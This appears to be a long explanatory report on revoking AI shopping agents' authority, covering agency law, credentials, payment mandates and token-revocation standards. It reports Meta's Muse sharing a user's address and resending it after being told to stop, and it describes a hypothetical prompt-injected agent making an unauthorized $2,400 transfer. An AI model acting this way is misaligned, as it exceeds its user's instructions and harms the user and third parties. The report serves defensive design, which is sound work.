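# Revoking an AI agent's authority and deciding who pays for its unauthorized acts

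## What authority an AI agent holds, and what it means to revoke it

An AI agent is software that uses AI to choose and take actions for a user without the user approving each one. People and firms now connect such software to their email, shop accounts, cards and banks so that it can buy, pay and sign for them. Revoking that power withdraws it permanently, whereas a freeze is a temporary block that the user can lift. The idea of revocation comes from agency law, the rules on what happens when one person acts for another. Judges developed those rules for brokers, clerks and employees, who mostly obey when told to stop, not for software that runs on a company's servers with working passwords.

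In an invented but ordinary case, a caterer lets an AI agent run her purchasing. It has the firm's card number, a login to the firm's bank, and access to the account she uses to sign documents online. She checks the card statement and finds two orders, of $900 each, for serving dishes she does not need. She then finds a $2,400 transfer to a supplier she has never heard of and a signed twelve-month contract for table linen, though she wanted linen for only one wedding. She stops the program by pressing the stop button in the agent's app. But the card still works, one of the dish orders has yet to ship, and the linen company has a contract with her name on it and does not know that anything is wrong.

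Agents that can do at least part of this reached ordinary consumers in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its assistant, Muse, on September 8. Six weeks later Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*. A quarter of them used it daily, shopping was the most common use, and the average purchase came to over $200. Account totals overstate regular use. The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which drew on internal data from a few weeks after the launch, reported that more than 3 million people prompted it at least once a week. OpenAI's rival product, Dots, was mainly for subscribers paying $100 a month until December 2, when the company opened it to the $20 plan and to Europe, according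 to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

Muse and Dots reach the user's money in different ways. Muse makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a company that links apps to bank accounts, as Сизов (2026) noted in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. The Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reported in *OpenAI向全球ChatGPT Plus用户推送智能体Dots，支持自动盯降价与授权付款* that Dots can log in to websites with passwords from the user's password manager, once the user agrees, and that it pays through a wallet. The card network issues substitute card details for the wallet, so neither Dots nor the shop sees the real number, and the user confirms the goods, the total and the card with a face scan or fingerprint. This is fairly strict, but the confirmation covers payments through the wallet, not everything Dots can do with a login. Once logged in, an agent can do whatever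 the account allows, which at a shop with a saved card could include making purchases. It can often click "I agree" as well, and many online contracts require no other signature.

### The program, the credentials and the authority

The caterer's stop button halted the running program. She might also want to cancel its credentials and end its legal authority, which halting the program does not automatically do.

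Dots users can watch what the agent is doing and delete tasks they no longer want in an activity view, 凤凰网科技 reported. Closing the app is not enough to stop the agent, since OpenAI pitched Dots as continuing to work afterwards, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Halting the program does not cancel orders it has already sent, and it may not stop other programs that the agent enlisted for part of the job, further down what engineers call the delegation chain.

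Credentials are the data an agent presents to prove it may act, such as a password, an access token, a card number, or a signing key. The bank or shop that checks them decides whether to accept them, and it generally can't tell that the agent has been stopped. So after an agent is stopped, any person or program with a copy of its password can still get into the account. Cancelling the credentials, on the other hand, doesn't stop the agent, which can still send emails that make promises or use another login the user forgot she had shared.

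Legal authority is harder to picture because no computer stores it. It depends on the words and actions of the principal, the person or firm on whose behalf an agent acts. A counterparty is anyone who deals with the principal through the agent. The caterer is a principal, and her bank, the dish merchant and the linen company are counterparties.

Actual authority is the power a principal has given an agent, including power she never spelled out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. that a document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the post office $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose FedEx, because a reasonable person in the same position could have read the order that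 way. In a similar example, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) has the boss set a limit of $100. A $150 delivery then exceeds the assistant's authority, and the assistant personally owes the extra $50. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the user, the counterparty or the agent provider (the company that supplies and runs the software) has to bear the excess.

Apparent authority is power that a counterparty reasonably believes the agent has because of something the principal said or did. It can exist without actual authority, so a private decision to revoke may change very little. *Introductory Concepts in the Law of Agency* (Kleinberger, 2011) gives the example of a landowner who goes traveling and leaves a broker with a power of attorney, a document that lets him sell her land. If she changes her mind and telephones him to revoke his authority, his actual authority ends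 with the call. But he still has the document, and his apparent authority lasts for as long as a buyer who reads it can reasonably trust it. If she instead has someone take the document back without explanation, he cannot show it to new buyers, but those who have already seen it may still sign a contract.

In September 2026, technology reviewer Matt Robb let Meta's AI agent, Muse, handle a Facebook Marketplace listing. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, reports that Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed on a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup without Robb realizing that anyone was coming. According to *Muse Said He Was Home*, a post on the blog Chatbots Behaving Badly, Robb had given Muse permission to manage conversations with buyers and had supplied the address as the pickup location. He says he never agreed to a lower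 price or to letting the software decide when to disclose where he lived. Meta was investigating, and Sood thought it unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or used ones it already had. The buyer, who drove over for the pickup, had seen only first-person messages from Robb's own account.

Apparent authority fits that buyer imperfectly, because the doctrine is meant for someone who knows he is dealing with an agent and overestimates its powers, and this buyer did not know there was an agent. A court would probably still ask what Robb had done to make the buyer's belief reasonable, and Robb had put the software in charge of his account. What happened next matters more for revocation. Robb says he told Muse to stop sharing the address, but when he tested it with friends, it sent the address again. He had withdrawn permission in words, but the program still had the information and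 the means to send it.

### Whether software can be an agent in law

The usual answer is no. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a 2006 summary of American agency law that courts treat as authoritative, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control. A program is not a person and cannot agree to anything. The Restatement's commentary classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and Kleinberger calls the statutory phrase "electronic agent" an oxymoron. (Statutes can still let software form a binding contract, whatever its status.)

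Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, accepts that this is the apparent consensus but points out that its support is thin. The commentary includes the words "at present", which leave room for the rule to change with technology, and it cites only one article in support while omitting earlier scholarship that disagrees. Some critics note that agency law has always dealt with agents who use discretion and sometimes defy instructions, a description that fits current software fairly well. Others would treat agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying its rules to more autonomous programs. Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, thinks this is backwards. A principal is not liable for acts outside the agent's actual or apparent authority, so the more independently a program acts, the more agency law tends to make the program itself the responsible party, even though it cannot pay.

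Kolt uses agency law to analyze the problems AI agents pose, though he does not ask courts to apply it to software. He worries that an agent knows things the user does not, has to interpret vague instructions, and can use its power for more purposes than the user meant to allow. Incentives, monitoring and penalties more or less keep human agents in line, but he doubts that they will work on software that makes opaque decisions at great speed. He wants new technical and legal infrastructure.

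Desai and Riedl also want agency law "only by analogy", but their conclusion is less alarming. They argue that software is a tool, and that treating it as a human agent invites companies to use it to avoid responsibility. Air Canada tried roughly this after its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not want to give. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, an argument a Canadian tribunal rejected in 2024. Desai and Riedl's own remedy is mostly engineering. An AI agent can buy only if the seller's system cooperates, usually through an API (an interface by which one program makes requests of another), and engineers can build checks into the API. In principle, the seller's system could require proof of who the principal is and how far the agent's authority extends. Agency law does not require such proof from human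 agents and relies on the fear of liability instead.

A system that checks an agent's authority before each order could also check whether the user has withdrawn it, which is promising for revocation. It is unclear how far this applies today, since Robb's buyer was a man reading messages on a phone, and many agents still click through websites as a person would. Osmonbekov reported that in October 2026 Meta was working with Shopify and Walmart on a common standard for dealings between personal agents and businesses, and that Meta's finance chief expected adoption to be uneven. Desai and Riedl make a stronger point when they complain that Kolt concentrates on harm to principals and neglects third parties. A dispute over a revoked agent will very often be between a user who withdrew its authority and a merchant who never heard about it, neither of whom did anything obviously wrong.

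If the software is not the legal agent, someone who controls it might be. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous paper submitted to the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, notes that model developers, hosts, providers and users all steer the same program, and argues that only the provider could plausibly be the legal agent. The choice of agent affects who bears a loss at first. If the program is the caterer's tool, the linen contract looks like her own act, and saying she never told the program to make it is a weak defense. If agency rules apply by analogy, she can argue that the contract exceeded the program's authority, and the linen company can answer that it reasonably believed the program had that authority. If the provider is her agent, she may have a claim against it for going beyond her instructions, though its terms of service may limit that claim.

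On any of these views, effective revocation matters more for an AI agent than for a human one. A human agent who wants to keep the job behaves better because the principal can end it. The prospect of dismissal doesn't deter a program, so the value of being able to dismiss it depends entirely on whether the dismissal takes effect and how soon.

### The revocation window

The revocation window runs from the user's decision to revoke the agent's authority until the last counterparty refuses the agent. The caterer's case illustrates this with invented times.

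| Time | Event | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 2:00 p.m. | Wrongful act | The agent places the first unwanted order for dishes |
| Friday, 9:10 a.m. | Discovery | The caterer reads her card statement |
| Friday, 9:15 a.m. | The user's order | She decides to revoke, halts the program and emails the linen company; the window opens |
| Friday, 11:00 a.m. | Credentials go dead | The issuer has blocked the card, and she has changed the bank and signing passwords |
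| Monday, 8:30 a.m. | The last counterparty learns | The linen company reads her email and refuses the agent from then on; the window closes |
| Wednesday | Last in-flight act | The merchant ships the second batch of dishes and collects $900 on an approval it obtained before the block |

The technical part took an hour and three quarters. The window lasted nearly three days, and almost all of that time passed before someone opened an email. In law, that delay is a question of notice, which covers what a counterparty knows, has reason to know, or has learned in the way the law requires. But a merchant reached by telephone may learn of the revocation before the card stops working. The interval from Tuesday to Friday falls outside the window, so only earlier discovery or a tighter initial limit, not revocation, could have shortened it.

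### Five kinds of loss

A loss was never authorized if the user gave no power to whoever caused it. A thief who sets up his own AI agent with the caterer's stolen card number causes such a loss, and his use of an AI hardly matters.

In a loss beyond the agent's instructions, the agent has real authority but exceeds it, as with the year-long linen contract. Riedl and Desai call this the errant tool problem and cite a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Their discussion shows that the limit of an agent's authority can be unclear. An order for groceries reasonably implies "at the best cost", but during a bird-flu outbreak that does not settle whether the agent should pay a very high price or buy no eggs.

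A hijacked agent has genuine credentials and authority that was really granted, but an outsider is giving it orders. The caterer's $2,400 transfer might have happened this way, if the agent read an emailed invoice with hidden instructions to pay a new supplier. The bank would see an ordinary payment from a recognized login.

A loss after revocation comes from an act that begins after the user has withdrawn the agent's authority. Say the caterer's agent had delegated deliveries to a second program, and on Saturday that program sends the linen company a request to double the order. The company agrees because nobody there will read her email until Monday.

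An in-flight loss comes from an act that started before revocation and takes effect after it, as with the dishes that ship on Wednesday. Here, no one has disobeyed an instruction. Whether she can still stop the payment depends on how far it has been processed and on the payment system's rules.

These labels overlap. "Never authorized", "beyond instructions" and "hijacked" describe where the order came from, while "after revocation" and "in flight" describe its timing, so one payment can be both hijacked and in flight. The caterer could then make two arguments about the same $2,400: that the order was never hers, and that somebody could still have stopped the payment when she asked. The two arguments require different evidence and quite possibly different defendants.

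## Setting limits before the agent starts, so that its authority can be withdrawn

The caterer's agent was using her own card number and logins, which have no limits suited to a program. Blocking the card and changing the passwords on Friday disrupted her business as well. Any monthly supplier charges to that card will now be declined.

She could have avoided most of this by giving the agent its own credentials, with built-in limits, before it started work. Limits also help when the user can't revoke the agent's authority in time because she doesn't know that anything is wrong. For example, a payment system can refuse a purchase over $300 while the user is asleep.

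### Four ways to empower an agent

The crudest way to give an agent access is to share a password. The service then can't distinguish the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, treats this as impersonation. The user can cancel the agent's access by changing the password, but that also locks out everyone else who uses the same login, which might include the caterer's bookkeeper.

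OAuth is the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read your calendar or send email for you. The user logs in at the service itself and approves a list of permissions, and the service gives the app an access token that gives access only to what the list covers. The app never learns the password. The user can usually cancel the token on a settings page without affecting her own login or her other apps. But the service writes the list, and a permission to "make payments" may not limit how much the app spends or what it buys. Tokens also tend to expire quickly, so an agent on a long job has to renew them. If renewal is automatic, the agent can keep working until somebody cancels the renewal.

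South thinks OAuth works well when an agent stays within one organization's systems and the user is present, but less well when the agent works across organizations or unattended. An agent that orders from ten shops overnight does both. The permission list doesn't limit an agent that operates a web browser, because the agent clicks the same buttons as the user.

South proposes authenticated delegation, in which the agent would prove whom it is acting for and what that person delegated, while remaining identifiable as a separate party. This would greatly improve revocation, since a bank could refuse the caterer's agent and still serve the caterer. Revocation gets harder when the agent hands work to other agents, and South points out that there is no clear mechanism for narrowing the authority at each step. A sub-agent's credential should at least allow no more than its parent's and expire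 no later, but a shared expiry date doesn't ensure that cancelling the parent's credential early also cancels the sub-agent's.

A virtual card is a separate card number that draws on the user's existing account or card. The issuer or wallet can close it without affecting the original card. A network token is similar, but the card network issues the substitute number and can tie it to a particular merchant, device or agent. Muse can pay this way through Link, a wallet run by the payments company Stripe. According to Stripe, if a shop doesn't take Link directly, the wallet issues a single-use card number for the purchase once the user approves the total in the chat. After the agent has used that number, there is very little left to revoke. But if the agent keeps a virtual card for months, closing it also cuts off any subscription paid with it that the user wanted to keep.

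Finally, the user can approve a signed mandate, which states what the agent may buy. Its cryptographic signature exposes any later change. A mandate can be as narrow as one pair of shoes from one shop. Cancelling it should not affect anything else, but whether the user can cancel it herself depends on who designed the system.

| Credential | Who can cancel it | How finely | What else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
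| Shared password | The user, by changing it; the service, by locking the account | The whole account | Every other person, device or program that uses the login |
| OAuth access token | The user, usually in her account settings; the service | One app, sometimes one permission | The agent's other tasks at that service |
| Virtual card or network token | The issuer or wallet, usually at the user's request | One number | Wanted subscriptions on that number |
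| Signed mandate | Depends on the design, often the agent provider or wallet | One task or purchase | Usually nothing |

### Google's mandates, step by step

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025. Suppose the caterer uses it to have an agent order linen for one wedding while she is in the kitchen. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent first drafts two "open" mandates, which set conditions for the purchase instead of specifying the final order. The checkout mandate specifies acceptable products and shops, and the payment mandate covers amounts and payees. The agent sends both to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model, where she reads and approves them. The signed mandates include the agent's public key, so another program that steals them can't use them without the matching private key.

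She goes back to work. When the agent finds suitable linen, the shop signs the basket, and the agent signs a "closed" version of each mandate, tied to that basket. Her wallet checks the payment mandate before releasing a payment token, and the shop checks the checkout mandate before completing the order. If the basket breaks one of her conditions, the wallet and the shop have to refuse it.

These checks assume that the agent may misbehave. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* considers it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to hijack an agent, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker. If the caterer's agent was hijacked this way, a list of permitted payees would have blocked the $2,400 transfer, provided the agent had no other way to reach the money. But the caterer had given it her bank login, which it could use to get around the list.

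An AP2 payment mandate can set a range for the amount of each payment, a total budget, a list of payees, a range of dates, and how often and how many times the agent may pay. The expiry field is optional, but the specification recommends the shortest period in which the agent can finish the task, and the sample mandates last one hour.

AP2 has few provisions for revocation. The agent "should" provide a way to manage active mandates, but managing them through an outside wallet that obtained the user's approval is out of scope, as is passing a mandate from one agent to another. The protocol defines no message for cancelling a mandate and no step at which a shop checks whether the user has done so. None of its four general error codes is for a revoked mandate. An engineer could add a revocation check, because AP2 permits any field from the underlying credential format, which has one for looking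 up a credential's current status. The wallet can also decline to release a payment token, and the agent provider can destroy the agent's private key. But a user who taps "cancel" in the app relies on the agent provider to act on the request.

The mandates protect her only at shops that check them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) is a checkout standard that can carry AP2 mandates. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies that the mandate extension applies only when both the business and the agent's platform support it. A linen company that supported it could have checked a twelve-month contract against a mandate for one order and refused the agent, but the agent can still click "I agree" at any other company.

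### What the card networks and Stripe provide

*Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026), a draft numbered 0.1, is Mastercard's design for signed mandates. It uses three credentials, each valid for less time than the one before. The one that identifies the user and her card lasts about a year. Her instructions to an agent that will act alone last between 24 hours and 30 days, and the agent's final payment authorization lasts about five minutes. A 24-hour instruction signed on Tuesday morning would have expired two days before the caterer opened her card statement, while a 30-day one would still have been valid. Systems can check the amount, payee and merchant automatically, but the product's name, brand, color and size are included only for information, so an agent with permission to spend $900 at a catering supplier could buy the wrong dishes. The draft's overview leaves key management out of scope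 and describes no step for cancelling an instruction early.

AP2 and Verifiable Intent may become parts of one system. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, announced in April that it would develop standards from both. Kaushik, the group's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardizes how parties define and communicate consent, and Verifiable Intent standardizes how they record and verify it as evidence. This evidence is useful in a dispute over what the user authorized, but less so for showing whether she has since changed her mind, because a validly signed mandate looks the same either way unless somebody checks its current status.

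Mastercard's commercial service, Agent Pay, gives agents their own card tokens. Mastercard promises consumers "complete control over what the agent is allowed to purchase" and extends the promise to recurring payments. In practice, the caterer's control will depend on the settings her bank and agent provider offer, and on how soon a cancelled token stops working.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its web requests so that a shop can distinguish a recognized shopping agent from an ordinary bot. The signature doesn't show that the agent's user still wants it there, and if many users' agents share a key, cancelling the key stops them all. The permission to buy comes from a related product, Visa Intelligent Commerce. In the version described in the *Agentic Commerce Platform Developer Guide* from Cybersource, which Visa owns, the customer submits a purchase intent, the agent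 shows her some options, and it retrieves her tokenized card details only after she has picked one. Until then, she can stop the purchase by not choosing anything.

OpenAI and Stripe took a narrower approach with the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which uses a payment token instead of AP2's mandate. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* requires every token to have a maximum amount, a currency, a merchant, a checkout session and an expiry time, and the only usage pattern it permits is "one_time". A thief therefore can't use a copied token at another merchant, and an agent that goes wrong can't use its token twice. The reference lists a call to create a token but none to cancel one.

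According to Stripe's *Shared payment tokens*, the agent can revoke a Shared Payment Token, Stripe's implementation, at any time. Nobody can then create a payment with it, and Stripe notifies both the agent and the seller. "The agent" here is in practice the business that operates the software, so the buyer has to ask that business to revoke the token. Stripe's *Orchestrated Commerce Agreements API* (2026) also lets an agent or a seller end the agreement under which they exchange tokens. Since that agreement covers all buyers, ending it would presumably stop every customer who shops with that seller through that agent. A buyer who pays through Link has more control, because she can see what her agents have spent and manage the connected agents in the wallet, as Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains.

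The systems increasingly overlap. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* reports that Shared Payment Tokens now work with Visa's and Mastercard's tokens. One purchase might then involve a wallet, a Stripe token and a network token, each of which a different company can cancel.

### A bound on the loss

An agent that has gone wrong stops spending when it reaches its cap or when the revocation takes hold, whichever comes first. That gives a simple bound:

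**Loss ≤ min(C, n × v × (D + P)) + F**

C is the amount left under the spending cap, n is the number of purchases per hour, and v is the average value of a purchase. D is the number of hours the user takes to detect the problem, and P is the number of hours the revocation takes to propagate to the last counterparty. F is the value of in-flight acts.

If an agent makes 12 purchases an hour at $40 each, the user notices after six hours, and the revocation takes another hour to propagate, the loss without a cap is 12 × $40 × 7, or $3,360. A spending cap with $300 left would limit the loss to $300. Purchases still being processed would add to either figure.

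The user doesn't know anything is wrong for the first six of those seven hours, so even instant revocation at every shop would save her only $480. The table compares instant revocation with limits she could have set in advance, leaving aside in-flight acts.

| What stops the agent | Purchases possible | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation, six hours to detect and one to propagate | 84 | $3,360 |
| Revocation that takes effect instantly on detection | 72 | $2,880 |
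| Credential expires two hours after the trouble starts | 24 | $960 |
| Total cap with $300 left | 7 | $280, and never more than $300 |
| Use count with five purchases left | 5 | $200 at the average price |

A use count still limits the loss when revocation is late, because it falls with every purchase and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem or sending a message. But it doesn't limit the price of each purchase. An agent with five uses could buy five commercial ovens, so the count also needs a per-purchase limit. With five uses and a limit of $60 per purchase, the loss can't exceed $300.

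The same caution applies to v. If v is an average, the uncapped figure is only an estimate, because one $5,000 purchase in the first five minutes would exceed it. For the worst case, v must be the largest purchase the credential allows, but the cap needs no such adjustment.

A user can affect every term except F by choosing limits in advance. In an AP2 mandate, the budget sets C and the range for each payment limits v. The frequency setting can reduce the rate from 12 purchases an hour to, say, one a week, and an expiry date ends the spending even if nobody detects the problem. If the wallet sends an alert for each purchase, detection time might fall from six hours to ten minutes, in which an agent buying 12 times an hour would make two purchases.

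The cap works only if spending is counted accurately, but an agent may run as several copies at once, and a signed document can't keep a running total. *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) makes this point and proposes that the system reserve part of the budget before each act, carry out the act, and then record the result. *EP Bounded Capabilities* (IETF, 2026), a later draft of the proposal and not an adopted standard, requires all copies to use one authoritative record. Otherwise, the operator may promise only a separate budget for each copy. If three copies each keep their own count, they can spend up to $900 under a $300 cap. The draft leaves it to others to decide how revocations are distributed.

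AP2 deals with part of this problem by forbidding an agent to present an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed, except when the mandate is for recurring payments. The rule binds the agent, which the design treats as a potential attacker, so under AP2 the non-AI part of the agent's software should enforce it. Wallets, networks and payment processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

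A monthly cap of $300 can also allow $600 of spending if the trouble starts on the 30th and lasts until the 2nd, because the cap resets on the 1st. Caps on separate credentials add up, and if one credential has no cap, like the caterer's bank login, the total doesn't limit the loss. If the system deducts a purchase from the cap on approval, the $300 already includes orders in flight. If it waits until the merchant collects, F comes on top of the cap, and the cap would not stop a charge like the one for the caterer's second batch of dishes.

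None of this limits what an agent can promise. The linen contract may not have required any payment on the day the agent signed it, so a payment cap might not have stopped it.

### What tight limits cost

Requiring an agent to ask about everything defeats much of the purpose of having one. With Link's wallet, Stripe requires the user to review each request before the agent gets a card number or token. For the agent in the example, that would mean a prompt every five minutes. South expects users to face thousands of authorization requests as agents multiply, and to approve them by reflex. Reflexive approval may leave the user worse off than no prompt, because there is then a record that she agreed to the bad purchase. Who pays under the networks' terms is a separate question, but such a record is unlikely to help her.

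Stripe plans to let people set spending limits and choose when an agent may act without asking. That would make the wallet more convenient, but the limits would matter more because a person would no longer check each total.

Tight limits also block purchases that the user wanted. A $300 cap blocks a $290 order once the shop adds $15 for delivery. Subscriptions are more awkward because the charge arrives weeks after the user set the limit. *Stripe shared payment tokens*, a guide from the billing software company Orb, warns that Stripe will immediately reject a charge to a revoked, expired or used-up token. Orb then skips its usual reminders and retries, and it won't switch to another payment method because that would bypass the customer's limits. This is the right behavior if the customer meant to stop paying, but a customer who only set the cap a little low is left with an unpaid invoice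 that she may not know about.

Under AP2, a shop or wallet that can't confirm that a purchase meets the conditions can return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket herself, instead of refusing the purchase outright. The order can still go through if she approves it before the linen sells out.

It helps to tighten whichever limits the task doesn't need to be loose. One of AP2's examples is an instruction to buy two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, for no more than $1,000. A one-hour mandate would be useless if the sale is weeks away, but the mandate can last for weeks if it allows only one purchase from one seller. A late revocation can then cost at most $1,000. Restocking a kitchen takes many small orders, so a low weekly budget and a short list of suppliers suit it better than a cap on the number of purchases. If the caterer had set a $500 limit per payment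 and a list of known suppliers, and kept her bank login to herself, the agent could not have made the dish orders or the transfer. But she would have had to approve every genuine $900 order by hand, perhaps a few times a month in wedding season.

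## Cancelling the agent's credentials and halting work already under way

The caterer set none of these limits, so on Friday morning her further losses depend on how quickly she can cancel the agent's credentials. The order in which she cancels them also matters, because the agent can use some credentials to obtain others.

1. Block new spending by freezing the card and any wallet the agent can use.
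2. Cancel the root credentials, meaning those that can produce further credentials.
3. Cancel the derived credentials, such as access tokens, open login sessions and whatever the agent passed to sub-agents.
4. Look for queued orders, reservations and scheduled jobs, and cancel each one.
5. Confirm with each service that the agent can no longer act there.

She freezes the agent's spending first because a freeze is quick and she can lift it if she was wrong about the agent. The card issuer approves most purchases one at a time, so it can start refusing new ones almost at once. Some of the agent's other credentials may keep working for an hour or more after she cancels them.

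Root credentials should be cancelled before derived ones, because an agent that still holds a root credential can use it to get new derived ones. In OAuth, the root is usually a refresh token, a long-lived credential that the agent's software exchanges for new access tokens. An email login is a root credential in a looser sense, since anyone who can read the caterer's inbox can probably reset her other passwords. If the agent handles her email, she should disconnect the agent from her inbox before she changes her bank password.

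The stop button is worth pressing, at any point in this sequence. However, *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks did not reliably prevent effects after the stop.

### Cancelling a token at the company that issued it

A company that issues OAuth tokens keeps track of them with an authorization server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) sets out the standard request for cancelling a token. The agent's software sends the token to the server, which checks that it issued the token to that software and then invalidates it.

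The standard requires servers to be able to cancel refresh tokens but only recommends that they be able to cancel access tokens. When a server that can do both cancels a refresh token, it should also cancel every access token that came from the same grant. When it cancels an access token, it may leave the refresh token active, and the agent can then use that to get a new access token.

Only the software that holds the token can make this request, which is a problem when the user no longer trusts that software. But the standard also allows for users withdrawing the whole grant themselves, so the caterer should do that on the bank's or shop's settings page rather than rely on the agent's app to make the request.

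A success code from the server is weak evidence that the agent is locked out, because the server sends the same code whether it has just cancelled a live token or received one that was already invalid. If the agent's software mistakenly submits last week's expired token for cancellation, it gets a success code while this week's token still works. If the server replies that it is unavailable, the software has to assume that the token still exists.

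Lodderstedt and colleagues call the invalidation immediate but acknowledge that it may reach some servers before others. The larger delay usually depends on how the shop or bank that accepts the token checks it. Some tokens are reference numbers, so the shop's system has to check with the issuer what each one allows, and cancellation takes effect at the next check. Other tokens are self-contained. They contain the permissions, the expiry time and the issuer's signature, so the shop's system can check them without contacting anyone.

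That is fast and uses few resources, but a token's signature, like a mandate's, stays valid after cancellation. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces, notes that "you cannot un-sign bytes that are already in the wild". A shop that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept the token until it expires, even if the issuer has disabled the whole account. To refuse it sooner, the shop needs more recent information than the token contains.

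### How a shop learns that a token is dead

The simplest solution is to make access tokens expire so soon that shops don't need to check whether they have been revoked. If the tokens last 15 minutes and the caterer cancels the refresh token, the agent loses access everywhere within 15 minutes, including at shops she never notified. This puts more load on the issuer, because an agent that works around the clock renews a 15-minute token 96 times a day, compared with 24 times for a one-hour token. If the issuer's server goes down, every agent that is still authorized also loses access within 15 minutes.

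A shop can also ask the issuer for the token's current status. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardized this query. The essential field in the answer, "active", is either true or false. Asking before every purchase makes revocation nearly instant but adds traffic and delays each sale, so the standard lets shops save the answer and reuse it for a while. Richer warns that a revoked token still works during that time. Highly sensitive services can choose not to save answers, and no one may keep an answer past the token's stated expiry time.

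Live queries reduce privacy, because the issuer can see which shop is checking which token and when. The issuer should not tell the shop why a token is inactive, so the shop can't tell whether the user revoked the agent or the token merely expired. Withholding the reason protects the user's privacy, but it may not help her much if she later has to show that the shop knew she had withdrawn the agent's authority.

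Published status lists avoid most of the tracking. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a long row of bits in which each token has a numbered position. The token contains the list's web address and its own position. A shop downloads the signed list and checks the bit at that position to see whether the token is valid. At one bit per token, a list covering a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The issuer sees that the shop fetched the list, but can't tell which token it was checking. In November 2026 the specification had cleared technical review and was with the editors for publication. AP2's mandates leave room for this sort of status lookup.

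The list also supports a freeze, through a status called "SUSPENDED". Looker and colleagues caution that any status beyond valid and invalid reveals more about the holder to anyone who reads the list. An optional feature lets people look up a token's status at a past moment, but they advise most issuers to leave it out because it makes people easier to profile. In a dispute, though, the caterer could use it to show that her agent's token was already invalid when a shop accepted an order.

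A shop can keep a downloaded list and use it offline. The list's "ttl" value is the number of seconds the shop may keep a copy before it "should" fetch a new one. A reviewer at the IETF, which publishes these internet standards, cited that "should" as an example of wording that doesn't make clear how binding a rule is.

With pushed alerts, the issuer contacts the shop. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) gave final approval to the Shared Signals Framework, which carries security alerts between companies, and to two sets of alert types for it. It wrote them because a service that accepts a login from elsewhere often receives no further information after the login, although the session may last for days or weeks. One of the alerts is "session revoked", and the specification covers "robotic" users as well as human ones. Apple, IBM and Okta had adopted the protocols before the final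 approval.

An alert can arrive within seconds, but somebody has to set up the connection first. According to SGNL, an identity-security company that helped develop the framework, each stream of alerts runs between one sender and one receiver and can be paused or disabled. If ten shops each want alerts from five agent providers, they need 50 streams. A broken stream is hard to notice because a shop that receives no alert may assume nothing has happened. Even when an alert gets through, the shop decides how to respond. Identiverse's *CAEP Deep Dive Implementing Session Revocation and Authorization* (2023), a conference presentation, calls the alerts "non-prescriptive". The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for systems that exchange these alerts, but doesn't oblige a linen company to join.

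| Method | What sets the delay | When a connection fails | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived self-contained token | Time left until expiry | Shops can still check tokens, but agents can't renew them | The issuer sees renewals, not purchases |
| Live status query | How long the shop reuses an answer | The shop must refuse the agent or take a chance | The issuer sees which shop checks which token |
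| Published status list | Time between new lists, plus how long the shop keeps a copy | The shop can use its saved copy for a while | The issuer sees only that a shop fetched the list; outsiders can estimate how many tokens it revokes |
| Pushed alert | Delivery time, or how often the shop polls for alerts | The agent keeps working until the alert arrives | Each receiving company learns of the user's security event |

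Alerts and short-lived tokens work well together because the alert stops the agent in seconds at most shops, and the token's expiry stops it at shops that didn't receive the alert.

Revoking every token at once may suit a user who can't tell which one is causing the trouble. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a single request that makes a server revoke all of a user's tokens and ask her to log in again before it issues new ones. A company's security software or login provider would send the request, not the user directly. It would cut off the caterer's calendar and accounting apps along with the agent, which is tolerable during an emergency.

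### How long a dead token keeps working

For a self-contained token, the worst case is when the user revokes access just after the agent has renewed the token. Richer's example token lasts 6,000 seconds, or 100 minutes. If the caterer withdraws the grant one second after the agent gets such a token, a shop that checks only the signature and expiry time will accept it for another 99 minutes and 59 seconds.

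Status lists have two delays that add up. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every 15 minutes and lets shops keep a copy for an hour. If the caterer revokes the token at 9:01, just after the 9:00 list comes out, the token first appears as invalid in the 9:15 list. A shop that fetched the old list at 9:14 can keep using it until 10:14, 73 minutes after she revoked the token. The longest possible delay is 75 minutes, unless the token expires first.

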